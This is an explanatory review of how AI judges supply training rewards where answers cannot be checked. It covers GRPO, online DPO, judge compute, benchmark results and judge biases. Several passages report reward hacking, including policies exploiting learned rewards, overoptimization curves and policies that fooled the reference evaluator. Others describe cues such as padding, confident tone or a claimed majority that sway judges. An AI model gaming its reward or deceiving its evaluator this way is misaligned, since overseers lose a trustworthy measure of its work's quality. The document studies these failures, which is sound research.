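# Reasoning judges as a source of training rewards where answers cannot be checked: when more judge compute helps and when it does not

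## AI judges, judge compute and training rewards

An AI judge is a language model that evaluates another language model's output. Developers use judges to rank chatbots on benchmarks and, increasingly, to train them. In training, the judge gives each output a score or a verdict, and the training algorithm adjusts the model being trained, called the *policy*, to make well-scored outputs more likely. The judge that supplies these rewards is the *training judge*. A judge can use more computation on each verdict, for instance by generating a page of reasoning before it gives a score. This extra *judge compute* often helps on fixed tests of judging. It is much less clear whether it also produces better policies, and the experiments on that question partly disagree.

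### Why some tasks need a judge

In reinforcement learning, the model being trained (the policy) produces an attempt, the attempt is scored, and the algorithm makes high-scoring attempts more likely next time. This works readily when a program can compute the score. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), a paper from the Chinese company DeepSeek, describes training a model on maths, coding and logic problems with simple rules as the reward. The rules checked whether a maths answer matched the known answer and whether code passed its tests. During training, the model's accuracy on AIME 2024, an American high-school maths competition, rose from 15.6% to 77.9% without any human examples of reasoning to copy. Such rules take little compute to run, and they give no reward for a wrong answer, however persuasive it is.

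Essays, advice and research have no answer key. Brown-Cohen and Kenton, who work on alignment at Google DeepMind, call such tasks "fuzzy" in *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (RLAIF is reinforcement learning from AI feedback). They point out that even coding is partly fuzzy, since good code is maintainable as well as correct. Human graders can't keep up, because a single attempt by an AI agent can run to millions of tokens, the word fragments that models read and write. Brown-Cohen and Kenton expect each generation of AI systems to supply rewards for the next.

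Training on maths, where answers can be checked, can also improve open-ended conversation, but in one study it helped much less than training on chat prompts. In *Where and What to Reward?*, Yin, Fu and colleagues (2026) trained the same small model several times with one optimiser and 5,000 prompts per run, changing only the prompts and the source of reward. Maths prompts with a rule-based checker raised the model's score on AlpacaEval 2, a test of open-ended conversation, from 4.3 to 29.9. Chat prompts with a learned reward model raised it to 61.2, and the two runs scored almost the same on a standard maths test (79.8 and 79.2). However, AlpacaEval 2 has no answer key, and Yin and colleagues used another language model to decide which responses won, so the evidence that a judge's rewards improve conversation also depends on a judge.

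DeepSeek did not use learned rewards in reasoning training because it had seen policies exploit them. In the last stage of training the released model, it used preference-based rewards for only the final 400 of 1,700 steps. *DeepSeek-R1* names writing as a task for which a reliable reward is hard to build.

### One training step

A common algorithm for this kind of training is GRPO, short for group relative policy optimization, which DeepSeek introduced in *DeepSeekMath* (2024). Suppose the prompt asks for a short speech for a retiring colleague. The policy writes a group of different speeches, and the judge scores each of them. Group sizes vary: *DeepSeekMath* used 64 responses per prompt, *DeepSeek-R1* used 16, and Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training*, used 8. GRPO then turns each raw score $r_i$ into an *advantage* $A_i$,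 which expresses how good the response is relative to the others in its group:

$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \text{mean}(r_1, \dots, r_G)}{\text{std}(r_1, \dots, r_G)}$$

Here $G$ is the number of responses and std is the standard deviation, a measure of how spread out the scores are. With four speeches and a judge that scores from 0 to 9, some made-up cases look like this:

| Judge's scores | Resulting advantages |
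|---|---|
| 3, 5, 6, 8 | −1.39, −0.28, +0.28, +1.39 |
| 3, 9, 6, 8 | −1.53, +1.09, −0.22, +0.65 |
| 6, 6, 6, 7 | −0.58, −0.58, −0.58, +1.73 |

The update makes tokens more probable in responses with a positive advantage and less probable in responses with a negative one. Every token in a response gets the same advantage, so a clumsy sentence in the best speech becomes more probable along with the rest. To keep each update small, GRPO divides each token's new probability by its old one and stops rewarding further change once the ratio leaves a set range, such as 0.8 to 1.2. Many set-ups also add a KL penalty, which grows as the policy's outputs drift from those of a fixed reference model. The policy then writes new responses to new prompts, and the cycle repeats.

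A judge that scores every speech two points too high does no harm, because the mean rises by the same two points. In the second row of the table, the judge gave a mediocre speech 9 when it deserved 5. That speech now gets the largest push upwards, and the speech with a score of 6 goes from being mildly encouraged to mildly discouraged, although nothing about it has changed. In the third row, the judge gave the speeches nearly equal scores, yet the speech that won by one point receives a larger advantage than any speech in the other rows, because dividing by a small spread magnifies small differences. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) describes this as a bias of GRPO. A small spread in a judge's scores may be noise, whereas with an answer key it reflects real differences in correctness.

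Online DPO is an alternative that needs only a choice between two responses. DPO, or direct preference optimization, trains a policy on pairs in which one response has beaten the other. The original, offline version uses a fixed collection of pairs, often written by other models. Guo, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Direct Language Model Alignment from Online AI Feedback*, replaced the collection with a loop: the current policy writes two responses to a prompt, a language model picks the better one, and the policy updates at once. For a prompt $x$, a winner $y^+$ and a loser $y^-$, the update reduces the loss

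$$-\log \sigma\left(\beta\left[\log\frac{\pi(y^+|x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y^+|x)} - \log\frac{\pi(y^-|x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y^-|x)}\right]\right)$$

where $\pi$ gives the policy's probability of writing a response, $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ gives that of a frozen reference model, $\sigma$ squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1, and $\beta$ is a constant. The bracket measures how much further the policy has moved towards the winner than towards the loser, so the loss falls as the policy comes to favour the winner. The size of the win plays no part. When human raters compared summaries from the two versions, they preferred the online policy's 64% of the time and the offline policy's 8%, with ties for the rest.

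Raychev, Lile and Rafailov (2026), in *Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models*, use online DPO for creative writing. Their judge compares each pair of stories twice, with the order swapped, and the trainer drops the pair if the verdicts cancel out. The judge therefore grades the pairs and also affects which ones the policy learns from.

### Kinds of judge

The older kind of judge is the *scalar reward model*, a language model with an extra output layer that produces a single number instead of text. It usually learns from pairs of responses in which the better one is labeled. An *answer-only judge* writes only its verdict, such as "A", "Yes" or "7". A *thinking judge* writes a chain of reasoning before its verdict.

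An answer-only judge can still give graded scores. In *Generative Verifiers*, Zhang, Hosseini and colleagues (2024) ask a model whether a solution is correct and use the probability it assigns to the word "Yes" as the score. Liu and colleagues similarly weight each mark from 0 to 9 by its probability, so two responses that would both have received a 7 can get different rewards.

Zhang and colleagues also give an example of what reasoning can add. In a school maths problem, two streaming services normally cost 10 dollars each, with 20% off for taking both. The solution under review missed the word "each" and put the bundle at 8 dollars instead of 16. A scalar reward model gave it a correctness score of 0.999. A thinking judge worked through the steps and found the mistake, and its average score over repeated attempts was 0.0015. But this solution contained a definite error, and a judge reasoning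 about a short story may have no comparable error to find. Zhang and colleagues also used their judges to pick the best of several finished solutions, not to train a policy.

Judges also differ in how many responses they evaluate at once. A *pointwise* judge scores one response alone, while a *pairwise* judge compares two and picks the better one. GRPO needs a number for every response, so Liu and colleagues convert pairwise verdicts into each response's win rate against the rest of its group. A group of eight responses needs eight pointwise scores but 28 pairwise comparisons, or 56 if the judge evaluates each pair in both orders. Liu and colleagues found that training with a pairwise judge took about six times as long as training with a pointwise judge on the same hardware.

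### Ways to spend judge compute

There are four main ways to give a judge more compute:

- Longer reasoning. The judge writes more tokens before its verdict.
- Repeated votes. The judge evaluates the same response several times, and the system averages the scores or takes a majority. Zhang and colleagues average 32 attempts, and DeepSeek-GRM, a judge model from 2025, relies on the same idea. An ordinary scalar reward model gains nothing from this, because it returns the same number every time.
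- More comparisons. The judge sees each response against more rivals, or sees each pair in both orders to offset a preference for whichever comes first.
- A larger model, which does more computation for every token.

Some of the judge compute can be used before the policy's training starts. To build its reward model for helpfulness, DeepSeek had a large model judge each pair of responses four times, with the responses in random order, and kept only the pairs with a clear average difference. The reward model trained on those labels then needed just one quick pass per response. A thinking judge has to write out its reasoning for every response the policy produces, and Liu and colleagues note that it can use at least as much compute as the policy.

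Experiments often change several of these things at once, or change something else as well. Raychev and colleagues trained their thinking judges by reinforcement learning and their answer-only judges by imitation of the correct verdicts, and they say they are comparing two training recipes, not isolating the effect of reasoning. Liu and colleagues trained their main thinking judges on a larger model's written reasoning, but did not use that reasoning to train their answer-only judges. A difference between policies in either experiment could come from the length of the judge's reasoning or from how the judge was trained.

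### Reward hacking

A policy trained against a judge for long enough tends to learn outputs that the judge wrongly scores highly. This leads to *reward hacking*, where the reward keeps rising while the quality it should measure stalls or falls. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022) contains the first careful measurements of this in language models, and later experiments on thinking judges follow its design.

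Tracking a policy's true quality throughout training would take a huge number of human ratings, which would be too expensive, so they used a model in place of human raters. This *reference evaluator*, which they called the "gold" reward model, had 6 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a network). In each of 100,000 pairs of responses, it labelled the one it scored higher as better. They trained smaller reward models, with between 3 million and 3 billion parameters, on these labels. They then trained a policy against one of the smaller models, while the reference evaluator scored the policy throughout without influencing its training.

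The training judge's score went on climbing. The reference score rose at first, reached a peak and then fell. For reinforcement learning, Gao and colleagues found that a simple curve fits the reference score:

$$R(d) = d\,(\alpha - \beta \log d)$$

Here $d$ is the distance the policy has moved from its starting point, measured as the square root of the KL divergence (the quantity a KL penalty limits). The constant $\alpha$ sets the early gains, and $\beta$ (not the $\beta$ in DPO) sets how quickly exploitation reduces them. The score peaks where the slope is zero, at $d = e^{\alpha/\beta - 1}$, so a modest reduction in $\beta$ can delay the decline considerably. In these experiments $\alpha$ hardly changed with the size of the training judge, so the higher reference scores from larger judges came mostly from a lower $\beta$. A KL penalty gave no better trade-off and acted much like stopping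 training early. A larger policy peaked at almost the same distance as a smaller one.

All of these were scalar reward models, so the 2022 results don't show whether reasoning or repeated votes would also delay the peak. The design is still in use. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026) uses a reference evaluator with 70 billion parameters and training judges with 0.6 to 4 billion, and both Liu and colleagues and Raychev and colleagues use the same design.

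The design is convenient, but the reference evaluator is itself a model that makes mistakes. The experiment treats its scores as the truth by definition, though outside the experiment they are only one more judge's ratings. Raychev and colleagues warn that their reference evaluator is not an independent measure of human writing quality. Liu and colleagues, a team from Meta and Yale, found policies that earned high scores from the reference evaluator with text that deceived it. In any experiment of this kind, a higher score from the reference evaluator therefore doesn't establish that a policy's work is better for the people who have to use it.

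## More judge compute on fixed tests: DeepSeek-GRM and later studies

A fixed test for judges is a set of prompts, each with two or more responses and a label marking the best one. A judge's *static accuracy* is how often it picks the labelled response; random guessing would give 50% on pairs. Running such a test takes far less compute than training a policy, and most of the evidence that extra judge compute helps comes from these tests. The most common is RewardBench, whose pairs fall into four categories: ordinary chat, harder chat ("Chat Hard"), safety, and reasoning (maths and code).

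On fixed tests, extra judge compute usually helps. How much it helps depends on the task, the judge's training and, to a surprising degree, the baseline.

### DeepSeek-GRM: principles, critiques and votes

In *Inference-Time Scaling for Generalist Reward Modeling*, Liu, Wang and colleagues (2025) aimed to build a judge that improves the more often it runs. (This team, from DeepSeek and Tsinghua University, is different from Liu and colleagues at Meta and Yale.) Their judge, DeepSeek-GRM, is a version of Google's open model Gemma-2 with 27 billion parameters. It reads a prompt and all the candidate responses, writes principles (criteria suited to that prompt), then critiques the responses and scores each from 1 to 10. For the retirement speech, the principles might be warmth and some detail specific to the colleague.

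The idea came from a small experiment on Chat Hard. Writing principles before scoring did not help GPT-4o, whose accuracy went from 76.1% to 75.9%. When the researchers kept only the principles that had led to correct verdicts, its accuracy rose to 77.8%. The untrained Gemma-2 gained more, from 59.1% without principles to 64.0% with its own and 68.0% with the filtered ones. The filter needs the answer key, so a judge could not use it in practice, but the result suggests that good principles improve accuracy and that a model may need training to write them.

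Training has two stages. First, existing models write principles and critiques for labelled examples, several times per example. The team discards attempts that reach the wrong verdict and examples that the model gets right every time, and DeepSeek-GRM learns to imitate the rest. For some examples the prompt reveals the correct answer, and the model sometimes takes shortcuts in its critique. The second stage uses GRPO to train the judge as the policy. The judge scores several responses and receives +1 if it gives the labelled best one the highest score and −1 otherwise, whether or not its critique is true.

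At test time the judge runs $k$ times with some randomness, each time with the responses in a new order and with new principles. The final score of response $i$ is the sum over the runs:

$$S_i^* = \sum_{j=1}^{k} S_{i,j}$$

Suppose a judge scores two speeches 7 and 7 on one run, 8 and 6 on another, and 6 and 7 on a third. In a single run, the first speech could tie, win clearly or lose narrowly, but over all three it leads 21 to 20. Adding scores also gives a finer scale, since 32 runs scored from 1 to 10 can produce any total from 32 to 320.

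Some runs produce poor principles or a careless critique. To filter these out, Liu, Wang and colleagues trained a second model, the *meta reward model*, to predict from the text of a run whether its verdict is correct. The system adds up the scores from only the half of the runs that this model rates highest. The table gives the average accuracy over four sets of benchmark results, including RewardBench.

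| How DeepSeek-GRM reaches its verdict | Average accuracy (%) |
|---|---|
| One run without randomness | 69.9 |
| One random run | 67.9 |
| 8 random runs, summed | 70.6 |
| 32 random runs, summed | 71.0 |
| Best half of 8 runs, by the meta reward model | 72.0 |
| Best half of 32 runs, by the meta reward model | 72.8 |

Voting over 32 runs scores 3.1 points higher than a single random run. But voting needs randomness, and randomness makes a single run worse. A developer with compute for only one run would turn the randomness off and get 69.9%, so the practical gain from 32 times the compute is 1.1 points. Most of the gain from voting comes from the first eight runs, and going from 8 to 32 adds 0.4 points. The meta reward model improves accuracy more than the extra votes do. Even when it picks just one of the 32 runs, accuracy is 71.5%, compared with 71.0% from adding up all 32.

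Voting also helped other judges less. Eight votes raised an ordinary prompted judge from 67.0% to 67.6%. A judge that writes a critique and then scores through a scalar output layer rose only from 68.5% to 68.8%, because its scores barely changed even when its critiques did.

On RewardBench, the 27-billion-parameter judge with 32 votes roughly matched a 671-billion-parameter model with the same training and one vote. Liu, Wang and colleagues also tested DeepSeek-R1, which writes very long chains of reasoning but lacked this training in judging. On 300 of the test items, it did worse than a 236-billion-parameter model that had gone through only the first training stage.

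A scalar reward model, the older kind of judge, still did better on the benchmark whose labels come from checkable answers. Built on the same Gemma-2, it scored 66.7%, against 59.8% for DeepSeek-GRM in one run and 63.2% with 32 runs and the meta reward model. On another benchmark, RMB, DeepSeek-GRM scored higher, at 69.0% against 57.9%, so an average over benchmarks can hide differences this large.

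### Judges with and without reasoning

To find out what reasoning contributes, one would train two judges on the same examples and let only one of them reason. *Reward Reasoning Model* (2025) comes close to this. Its thinking judges start from models that already reason (small Qwen models trained on DeepSeek-R1's outputs) and learn by GRPO on about 420,000 labelled pairs, again with +1 for the right verdict and −1 for the wrong one. An answer-only judge called DirectJudge starts from the same models and learns from the same pairs. These are the RewardBench results at 32 billion parameters:

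| Category | Answer-only (%) | Thinking (%) | Thinking, 16 votes (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chat | 96.1 | 94.7 | 96.1 |
| Chat Hard | 85.1 | 81.1 | 81.4 |
| Safety | 89.5 | 90.7 | 91.6 |
| Reasoning | 90.9 | 98.3 | 98.6 |
| Overall | 90.4 | 91.2 | 91.9 |

The thinking judge leads by 0.8 points overall, and nearly all of its advantage is in maths and code. On both kinds of chat it does worse than the judge that just answers. The pattern is similar at 7 billion parameters, where the thinking judge scores 10.5 points higher on reasoning, 4.8 lower on safety and 2.0 higher overall. On PandaLM, a test with human labels for qualities such as clarity and formality, the larger thinking judge agreed with people 78.8% of the time and DirectJudge 76.7%. Longer reasoning did help the thinking judges. When the researchers cut the reasoning off at various token limits, accuracy rose with the limit at all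 three model sizes tested.

Jayarao, Gupta and colleagues (2025), in *Explicit Reasoning Makes Better Judges*, found a much larger benefit. They used small models from the Qwen3 family, which can answer either directly or after a chain of reasoning, so the weights are identical in both modes. They presented every RewardBench pair in both orders and also tried cheaper ways of helping the answer-only mode. For the model with 4 billion parameters the results were:

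| Set-up | Chat (%) | Chat Hard (%) | Safety (%) | Reasoning (%) | Compute |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answer-only | 95.1 | 60.1 | 84.2 | 77.1 | 1× |
| Repeated verdicts, combined | 96.1 | 61.7 | 84.5 | 77.8 | 3× |
| Seven solved examples in the prompt | 94.3 | 69.4 | 91.7 | 79.2 | 8.2× |
| A rubric in the prompt | 93.2 | 68.9 | 95.3 | 78.5 | 1.3× |
| A stronger model's answer in the prompt | 95.1 | 70.3 | 90.0 | 85.7 | 1.4× |
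| Thinking | 96.1 | 78.8 | 87.7 | 96.1 | 1.8× |

Thinking adds 10.5 points on average for less than twice the compute, while combining repeated answer-only verdicts adds about one point for three times the compute. On safety, the rubric does much better. Jayarao and colleagues attribute this to the task, because whether a refusal is correct depends on a policy that the rubric states.

On Chat Hard, thinking raised Qwen3's accuracy by almost 19 points, yet the thinking judge in *Reward Reasoning Model* scored 4 points lower than DirectJudge, its answer-only rival. Training is a more likely explanation than the models' difference in size. The Qwen3 models had no specific training in judging, so in answer-only mode they had neither that training nor reasoning to rely on. DirectJudge had learned from hundreds of thousands of labelled pairs, which apparently taught it most of what reasoning would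 otherwise have supplied, except where the judge has to work through a proof or a program. If so, thinking greatly helps a judge that has had no specific training but adds rather little for one trained on good data, at least outside maths and code.

A judge can also be too small for thinking to make it accurate. The smallest Qwen3 model, with 0.6 billion parameters, stayed below 50% on Chat Hard and safety even with thinking enabled.

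### Picking the best of several answers

A judge can also improve a model's output without any training. In *best-of-N* sampling, the model writes N answers and the judge picks the one the user sees. The compute used for judging could instead be used to write more answers.

*Scaling Evaluation-Time Compute with Reasoning Models as Evaluators* (2025) tests this trade. The researchers prompted existing reasoning models to judge, without further training. They first used ProcessBench, a set of 3,400 attempts at maths problems in which people have marked the first wrong step, if there is one. Scores are given as F1, which runs from 0 to 100 and penalises both missed errors and false alarms. A 32-billion-parameter model scored 75.5 when it read each solution once, and 77.8 by majority vote over eight readings. Checking each step separately, with its own chain of reasoning, scored 78.6. This took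 about as much compute as the eight readings, since the average solution has between seven and eight steps. Combining the two methods scored 82.8. The best answer-only judge, which had 72 billion parameters and was trained on step-by-step labels, scored 78.3.

In the best-of-N test, three models answered questions from seven benchmarks in maths, code and science. An answer-only judge picked from 64 answers and a reasoning judge from 8, which made their total compute comparable. The reasoning judges did 4.3 to 6.6% better. With answer-only judges, the quality of the chosen answer also tended to level off or fall as the number of candidates grew, especially on code. This is a small-scale version of the effect Gao and colleagues measured in 2022, in which a judge that scores more candidates is more likely to give a bad one a high score. The effect was weaker with reasoning judges. Part of their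 lead on code may come from training data, because many of the answer-only judges were trained only on maths. Every question had a checkable answer, and the researchers note that they did not test creative or scientific writing.

Kwok, Li and colleagues (2026), in *LLM-as-a-Verifier*, looked at three other ways to spend compute, again with no training. Their judge, Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash, compares two attempts by an AI agent at the same task. It assigns each attempt a score on a scale with many levels. The system weights every level by its probability, as the Meta and Yale team did with marks from 0 to 9, and averages the results over several criteria and repetitions:

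$$R = \frac{1}{CK}\sum_{c,k} s_{c,k}$$

Here $s_{c,k}$ is the weighted score on criterion $c$ in repetition $k$, $C$ is the number of criteria and $K$ is the number of repetitions. The test on Terminal-Bench 2, a set of command-line tasks for agents, measured how often the successful attempt scored higher than the failed one. Moving from the coarsest scoring scale to one with 20 levels raised this rate from 73.1% to 77.5%, and going from one evaluation to 16 raised it from 74.7% to 77.5%. The team also split "is this correct?" into three criteria: whether the attempt met the specification, the output had the right format, and the logs were free of errors. Each criterion alone gave between 75.2% and 76.4%, and the three together gave 78.3%.

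One pair of attempts at speeding up a database query shows the effect of the finer score. Only one of the agents had properly checked that its new query returned the same results as the old one. A conventional judge on a scale of 1 to 5 compared the attempts 100 times. It preferred the right one 12 times and called a tie the other 88, so breaking the ties by coin toss would have made it right about 56 times. With 20 levels and the full probabilities, the judge was right 77 times and wrong 23. The conventional judge therefore did have a preference, but rounding to a whole number had removed most of it. Across the benchmark, a single evaluation with the finer score was about as accurate as 16 averaged evaluations with the coarse one.

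This is useful to anyone paying for a judge, because reading the probabilities costs almost nothing. Repetition has a harder limit, because averaging $K$ evaluations reduces the score's variance (its random scatter) in proportion to $1/K$ but doesn't correct mistakes the judge makes every time. Kwok and colleagues attribute the diminishing returns on difficult items to these shared mistakes.

By choosing among five attempts, the judge raised GPT-5.5's success on Terminal-Bench 2 from 83.1% to 86.5%. A perfect judge choosing from the same attempts would have reached 92.1%. On SWE-Bench Verified, a set of real software repairs, the judge raised success from 76.1% to 78.2%, while a perfect judge would have reached 84.4%. With all three methods scaled up, the judge therefore achieved between a quarter and two fifths of the possible improvement.

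### Policies trained with these judges

Hardly any of these studies train a policy. Liu, Wang and colleagues leave using DeepSeek-GRM in reinforcement learning to future work, and the experiments on evaluation-time compute go no further than best-of-N selection.

*Reward Reasoning Model* reports two training runs. In the first, a 7-billion-parameter policy learned by GRPO from questions without answers. It wrote eight responses per question, the 32-billion-parameter thinking judge compared each response with four random rivals, and Elo ratings, the system used in chess, turned the wins and losses into rewards. Accuracy on two tests of knowledge and reasoning, MMLU-Pro and GPQA, rose steadily during training. The second run used offline DPO on 80,000 prompts. It changed only the model that labelled the pairs, and measured the resulting policies on Arena-Hard, a set of difficult instructions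 on which another language model grades the answers:

| Source of the labels | Arena-Hard score |
|---|---|
| No training | 18.3 |
| GPT-4o | 51.9 |
| Thinking judge, 7B | 53.8 |
| Thinking judge, 32B | 55.4 |

The order of the scores fits the idea that better judges make better policies, but most error margins are between 2 and 3 points, so neighbouring scores overlap. A bigger problem is that this was the only experiment with a matched answer-only judge, DirectJudge, and neither run used it to train a policy. The results therefore can't separate the value of the reasoning from the value of the 420,000 labelled pairs.

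Kwok and colleagues added their judge's score to a checkable reward in reinforcement learning. In GRPO on maths problems, every answer in a group is often wrong early in training, so all of them get the same reward and the policy learns nothing from the group. The judge's score for the reasoning breaks these ties, and the policy reached a given accuracy in about 10% fewer steps. The gain was larger for a robot arm, where efficiency improved 1.8-fold and the final success rate was 76% instead of 69%. In both cases the answer key or the simulator still determined success, which limits how far a policy could drift towards merely raising the judge's score.

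### Where reasoning is wasted or does harm

In *Reasoning Is Not Free*, Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested when thinking helps a judge. They ran Qwen3 models of 1.7, 4 and 8 billion parameters with and without thinking on RewardBench, RewardBench 2 and JudgeBench. Thinking improved accuracy most, and for the least extra compute, in maths and coding. The gains on safety and knowledge questions were small, and in some cases thinking lowered accuracy.

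In individual cases, they found that reasoning helps when the judge has to verify something, such as the intermediate steps of a proof or the consistency of an argument. It is mostly redundant when the better response is obvious, as with short factual questions, where the judge usually reaches the same verdict with or without it. Sometimes reasoning hurts, because the judge brings in considerations unrelated to the request and abandons a correct verdict. This is worrying for non-verifiable domains, since a short story has few steps to verify and many considerations a judge could bring in. The case analysis is qualitative, though, so it gives little indication of how often each pattern occurs.

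Jayarao and colleagues counted how often only one mode of the 4-billion-parameter model judged correctly. On Chat Hard, it was the thinking mode in 22.5% of cases and the answer-only mode in 4.0%. On reasoning, the figures were 16.6% and 1.7%. On ordinary chat, they were 2.7% and 1.8%, so thinking made almost as many verdicts wrong as it corrected.

Jayarao and colleagues report that thinking takes 1.8 times the compute, while Zhang, Zhang and colleagues report that it takes between 3.4 and 11.2 times the tokens, depending on the dataset, for a Qwen3 model of the same size. The first figure counts arithmetic operations, including those used to read the prompt and both responses. That reading takes the same compute with or without thinking, so including it lowers the ratio. It is also why seven solved examples add so much compute in the earlier table, although they add nothing to the judge's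 output. In a training run, the longer wait for the judge's tokens may matter more than the number of operations.

Because thinking helps on only some items, Zhang, Zhang and colleagues trained a *router*, a small network that uses a numerical summary of the prompt and the two responses to decide whether the judge should think. Real queries may differ from the training examples, so the router is trained to maximise accuracy, within a fixed budget, on the least favourable mix of queries within a set distance of the training data. On data like that in its training set, it matched and often beat a judge that always thinks, using about half the compute. It can beat that judge because it also avoids some of the cases in which thinking does harm. On unfamiliar benchmarks, it still did better than switching thinking on at random for the same share of items. These benchmarks were fixed, whereas a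 policy in training keeps changing the kind of response it writes, so a router used there would constantly face new kinds of responses.

### Planted biases

Another kind of test checks whether a judge's verdict changes when something irrelevant is added to a pair of responses, such as a claim that most people prefer response B, a citation of an expert, or padding. Studies using such tests appear to contradict each other about thinking judges.

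Jayarao and colleagues found thinking judges more robust. When told that 90% of people favour one of the responses, the 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model gave consistent verdicts 91.8% of the time with thinking and 86.6% without. When the order of the responses was swapped, its verdicts were consistent 91.3% of the time with thinking and 83.4% without. Thinking judges were more consistent on average for all six cues they tried.

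Wang, Lou and colleagues (2025), in *Assessing Judging Bias in Large Reasoning Models*, warned that reasoning models tend to be more vulnerable to a claimed majority. They chose models that come in pairs, a reasoning model and a close relative that answers without extended reasoning, and attached the supposed majority to the wrong answer. On Emerton-DPO, a set of preference pairs, the results were:

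| Judge | Reasoning model? | Accuracy without cue (%) | Accuracy with cue (%) | Verdict unchanged (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | No | 76 | 65 | 81 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | No | 75 | 19 | 34 |
| Llama 70B trained on R1's outputs | Yes | 73 | 29 | 46 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | No | 70 | 25 | 55 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | Yes | 73 | 37 | 62 |

DeepSeek-R1's fall from 73% to 37% shows that reasoning doesn't make a model immune to majority opinion. In its written reasoning, the model often starts with an independent assessment, notices the conflict with the majority, and then gradually finds grounds for agreeing with it. But DeepSeek-V3, its closest relative without reasoning, fell further. The four preference datasets allow eight comparisons between related models with and without reasoning, and in seven of them the reasoning model kept its verdict more often. These results therefore don't support the warning.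 They are consistent with the finding by Jayarao and colleagues that reasoning usually helps a given model to resist. However, GPT-4o, which doesn't reason at length, resisted best, and differences between model families were larger than the effect of reasoning.

The drops are still far bigger than any in the Qwen3 study, partly because of the design. Wang and colleagues always put the majority behind the wrong answer, whereas a cue that can name either response will sometimes back the judge's existing choice and so change nothing. Many RewardBench pairs are also fairly clear-cut, while even the best judge in the table got only about three quarters of Emerton-DPO right without any cue. Uncertainty doesn't fully explain the difference, because accuracy was even lower on another dataset, Truthy-DPO, yet the claimed majority reduced it less there. Weakness in small models doesn't explain it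 either, since the Qwen3 model is by far the smallest of them.

On factual questions with ten options, a claimed majority had much less effect. DeepSeek-R1's accuracy fell from 92% to 82% on maths and rose from 76% to 81% on chemistry. An expert's endorsement of the wrong answer did more harm on these questions, lowering average accuracy by 11 to 17 points depending on the subject. On chemistry, it cut DeepSeek-V3's accuracy from 51% to 20%, but DeepSeek-R1's only from 91% to 78%. In the Llama pair, however, the reasoning model lost more accuracy on history, falling from 61% to 29% while the ordinary model fell from 69% to 52%. A judge that can work out the answer for itself has grounds to reject the expert's answer, and DeepSeek-R1 could do this much better in chemistry than the other models.

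Model family clearly affects position bias. On Emerton-DPO, DeepSeek-R1 was right 85% of the time when the better response came second and 60% when it came first. DeepSeek-V3 favoured the second response more strongly, at 93% and 39%. Llama 3.3 favoured the first response, but the version trained on DeepSeek-R1's outputs slightly favoured the second, so the training may have passed on the bias along with the reasoning. Wang and colleagues suspect that these models treat whatever comes later as a conclusion. To test this, they inserted a line between the responses that reads like someone pausing to think, and the DeepSeek models shifted further towards the second response.

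Small differences in these results deserve little weight, because DeepSeek-V3's accuracy on Emerton-DPO without any cue ranges from 54% to 70% across the experiments in Wang and colleagues' paper. Counting changed verdicts can also mislead, because a judge that wavers at random looks biased, and a judge that was wrong from the start can look steady. Zhou, Huang and colleagues (2026) distinguish error from bias in *Toward robust LLM-based judges*. In their terms, a judge that prefers "the square root of 36 is 7" has made an error, whereas a judge that changes its verdict because a wrong answer got longer or more confident is biased. Their benchmark covers 12 kinds of bias, with 500 starting examples for each. It uses a strong model to remove cases in which editing a response actually changed which one is better, and it counts only verdicts that were right before the edit.

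They also sort biases by where the cue appears, which matters for training because a policy controls only some of the cues. It can learn to add length, confident tone, formatting or citations if the judge rewards them. It doesn't control a claimed majority, which usually appears in the judge's instructions, or the order of the responses, which the developer sets and can reverse to have each pair judged both ways. Thinking reduces length bias but doesn't remove it. When Jayarao and colleagues had another model pad the worse response in Chat Hard pairs, the 4-billion-parameter judge's consistency was 59.5% without thinking and 71.9% with it.

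## Agreement with human readers and experts

A judge's accuracy on short stories is its rate of agreement with particular people, because the labels record what those people preferred rather than whether an answer is right, as they would for maths solutions. That rate depends on who the people were, how the researchers collected their opinions, and how often they agreed with each other.

### Creative writing

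Results on two creative writing benchmarks seem to conflict on whether reasoning helps a judge. Reasoning made a trained judge worse on LitBench, but the best judge on WritingPreferenceBench, by a wide margin, was one that reasons.

*LitBench* (Fein, Russo and colleagues, 2025) pairs stories from r/WritingPrompts, a Reddit forum where people write fiction to a prompt and readers upvote what they like. The story with more upvotes counts as the better one. Older stories have had more time to collect votes, so the researchers kept a pair only if the winner was posted later and still led by a clear margin. Longer stories won 65% of the remaining pairs, so the researchers removed pairs until length gave no advantage. This left 2,480 pairs for testing and 43,827 older pairs for training.

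They then trained several judges on the same pairs. A scalar reward model built on Llama 8B agreed with the votes 78% of the time, and an answer-only judge did almost as well. A thinking judge reached 72%, slightly below the 73% that Claude 3.7 Sonnet reached with no training on these stories.

Fein and colleagues suggest that written reasoning adds noise when judging literary quality. This judge's training may also matter, because it learned to reason by imitating explanations written by GPT-4.1. GPT-4.1 agreed with the votes only 70% of the time, so the judge may have picked up its preferences along with its arguments. The answer-only judges learned from the votes alone. Among the untrained models, long reasoning made little difference: DeepSeek-R1 scored 71% and DeepSeek-V3 70%, while OpenAI's o4-mini and GPT-4.1 both scored about 70%.

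People wrote all the stories in LitBench, but a training judge has to grade stories written by a model. Raychev and colleagues later trained story-writing policies with judges based on this dataset. To test whether the scalar model's scores also match readers' preferences on model-written stories, Fein and colleagues had GPT-4.1 and GPT-4o write 64 stories for each of 40 prompts. They then asked 46 crowdworkers to compare the highest-scoring story with the lowest-scoring one. In the version published in 2026, they report that readers chose the highest-scoring story 56.4% of the time. That is a weak preference given that the pairs came from the top and bottom of 64 stories, although Claude 3.7 Sonnet did no better than chance on the same pairs.

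*Beyond Correctness* (Ying, Li and colleagues, 2026) introduces WritingPreferenceBench, which contains 1,200 English and 600 Chinese pairs of texts by 20 language models. The texts cover 51 kinds of writing, from poems to product manuals. After a filter removed texts with factual or serious grammatical errors, trained annotators scored the rest from 0 (unusable) to 3 (good enough to publish). The researchers kept a pair only if at least two of three annotators preferred the same text and the scores differed by a point or more.

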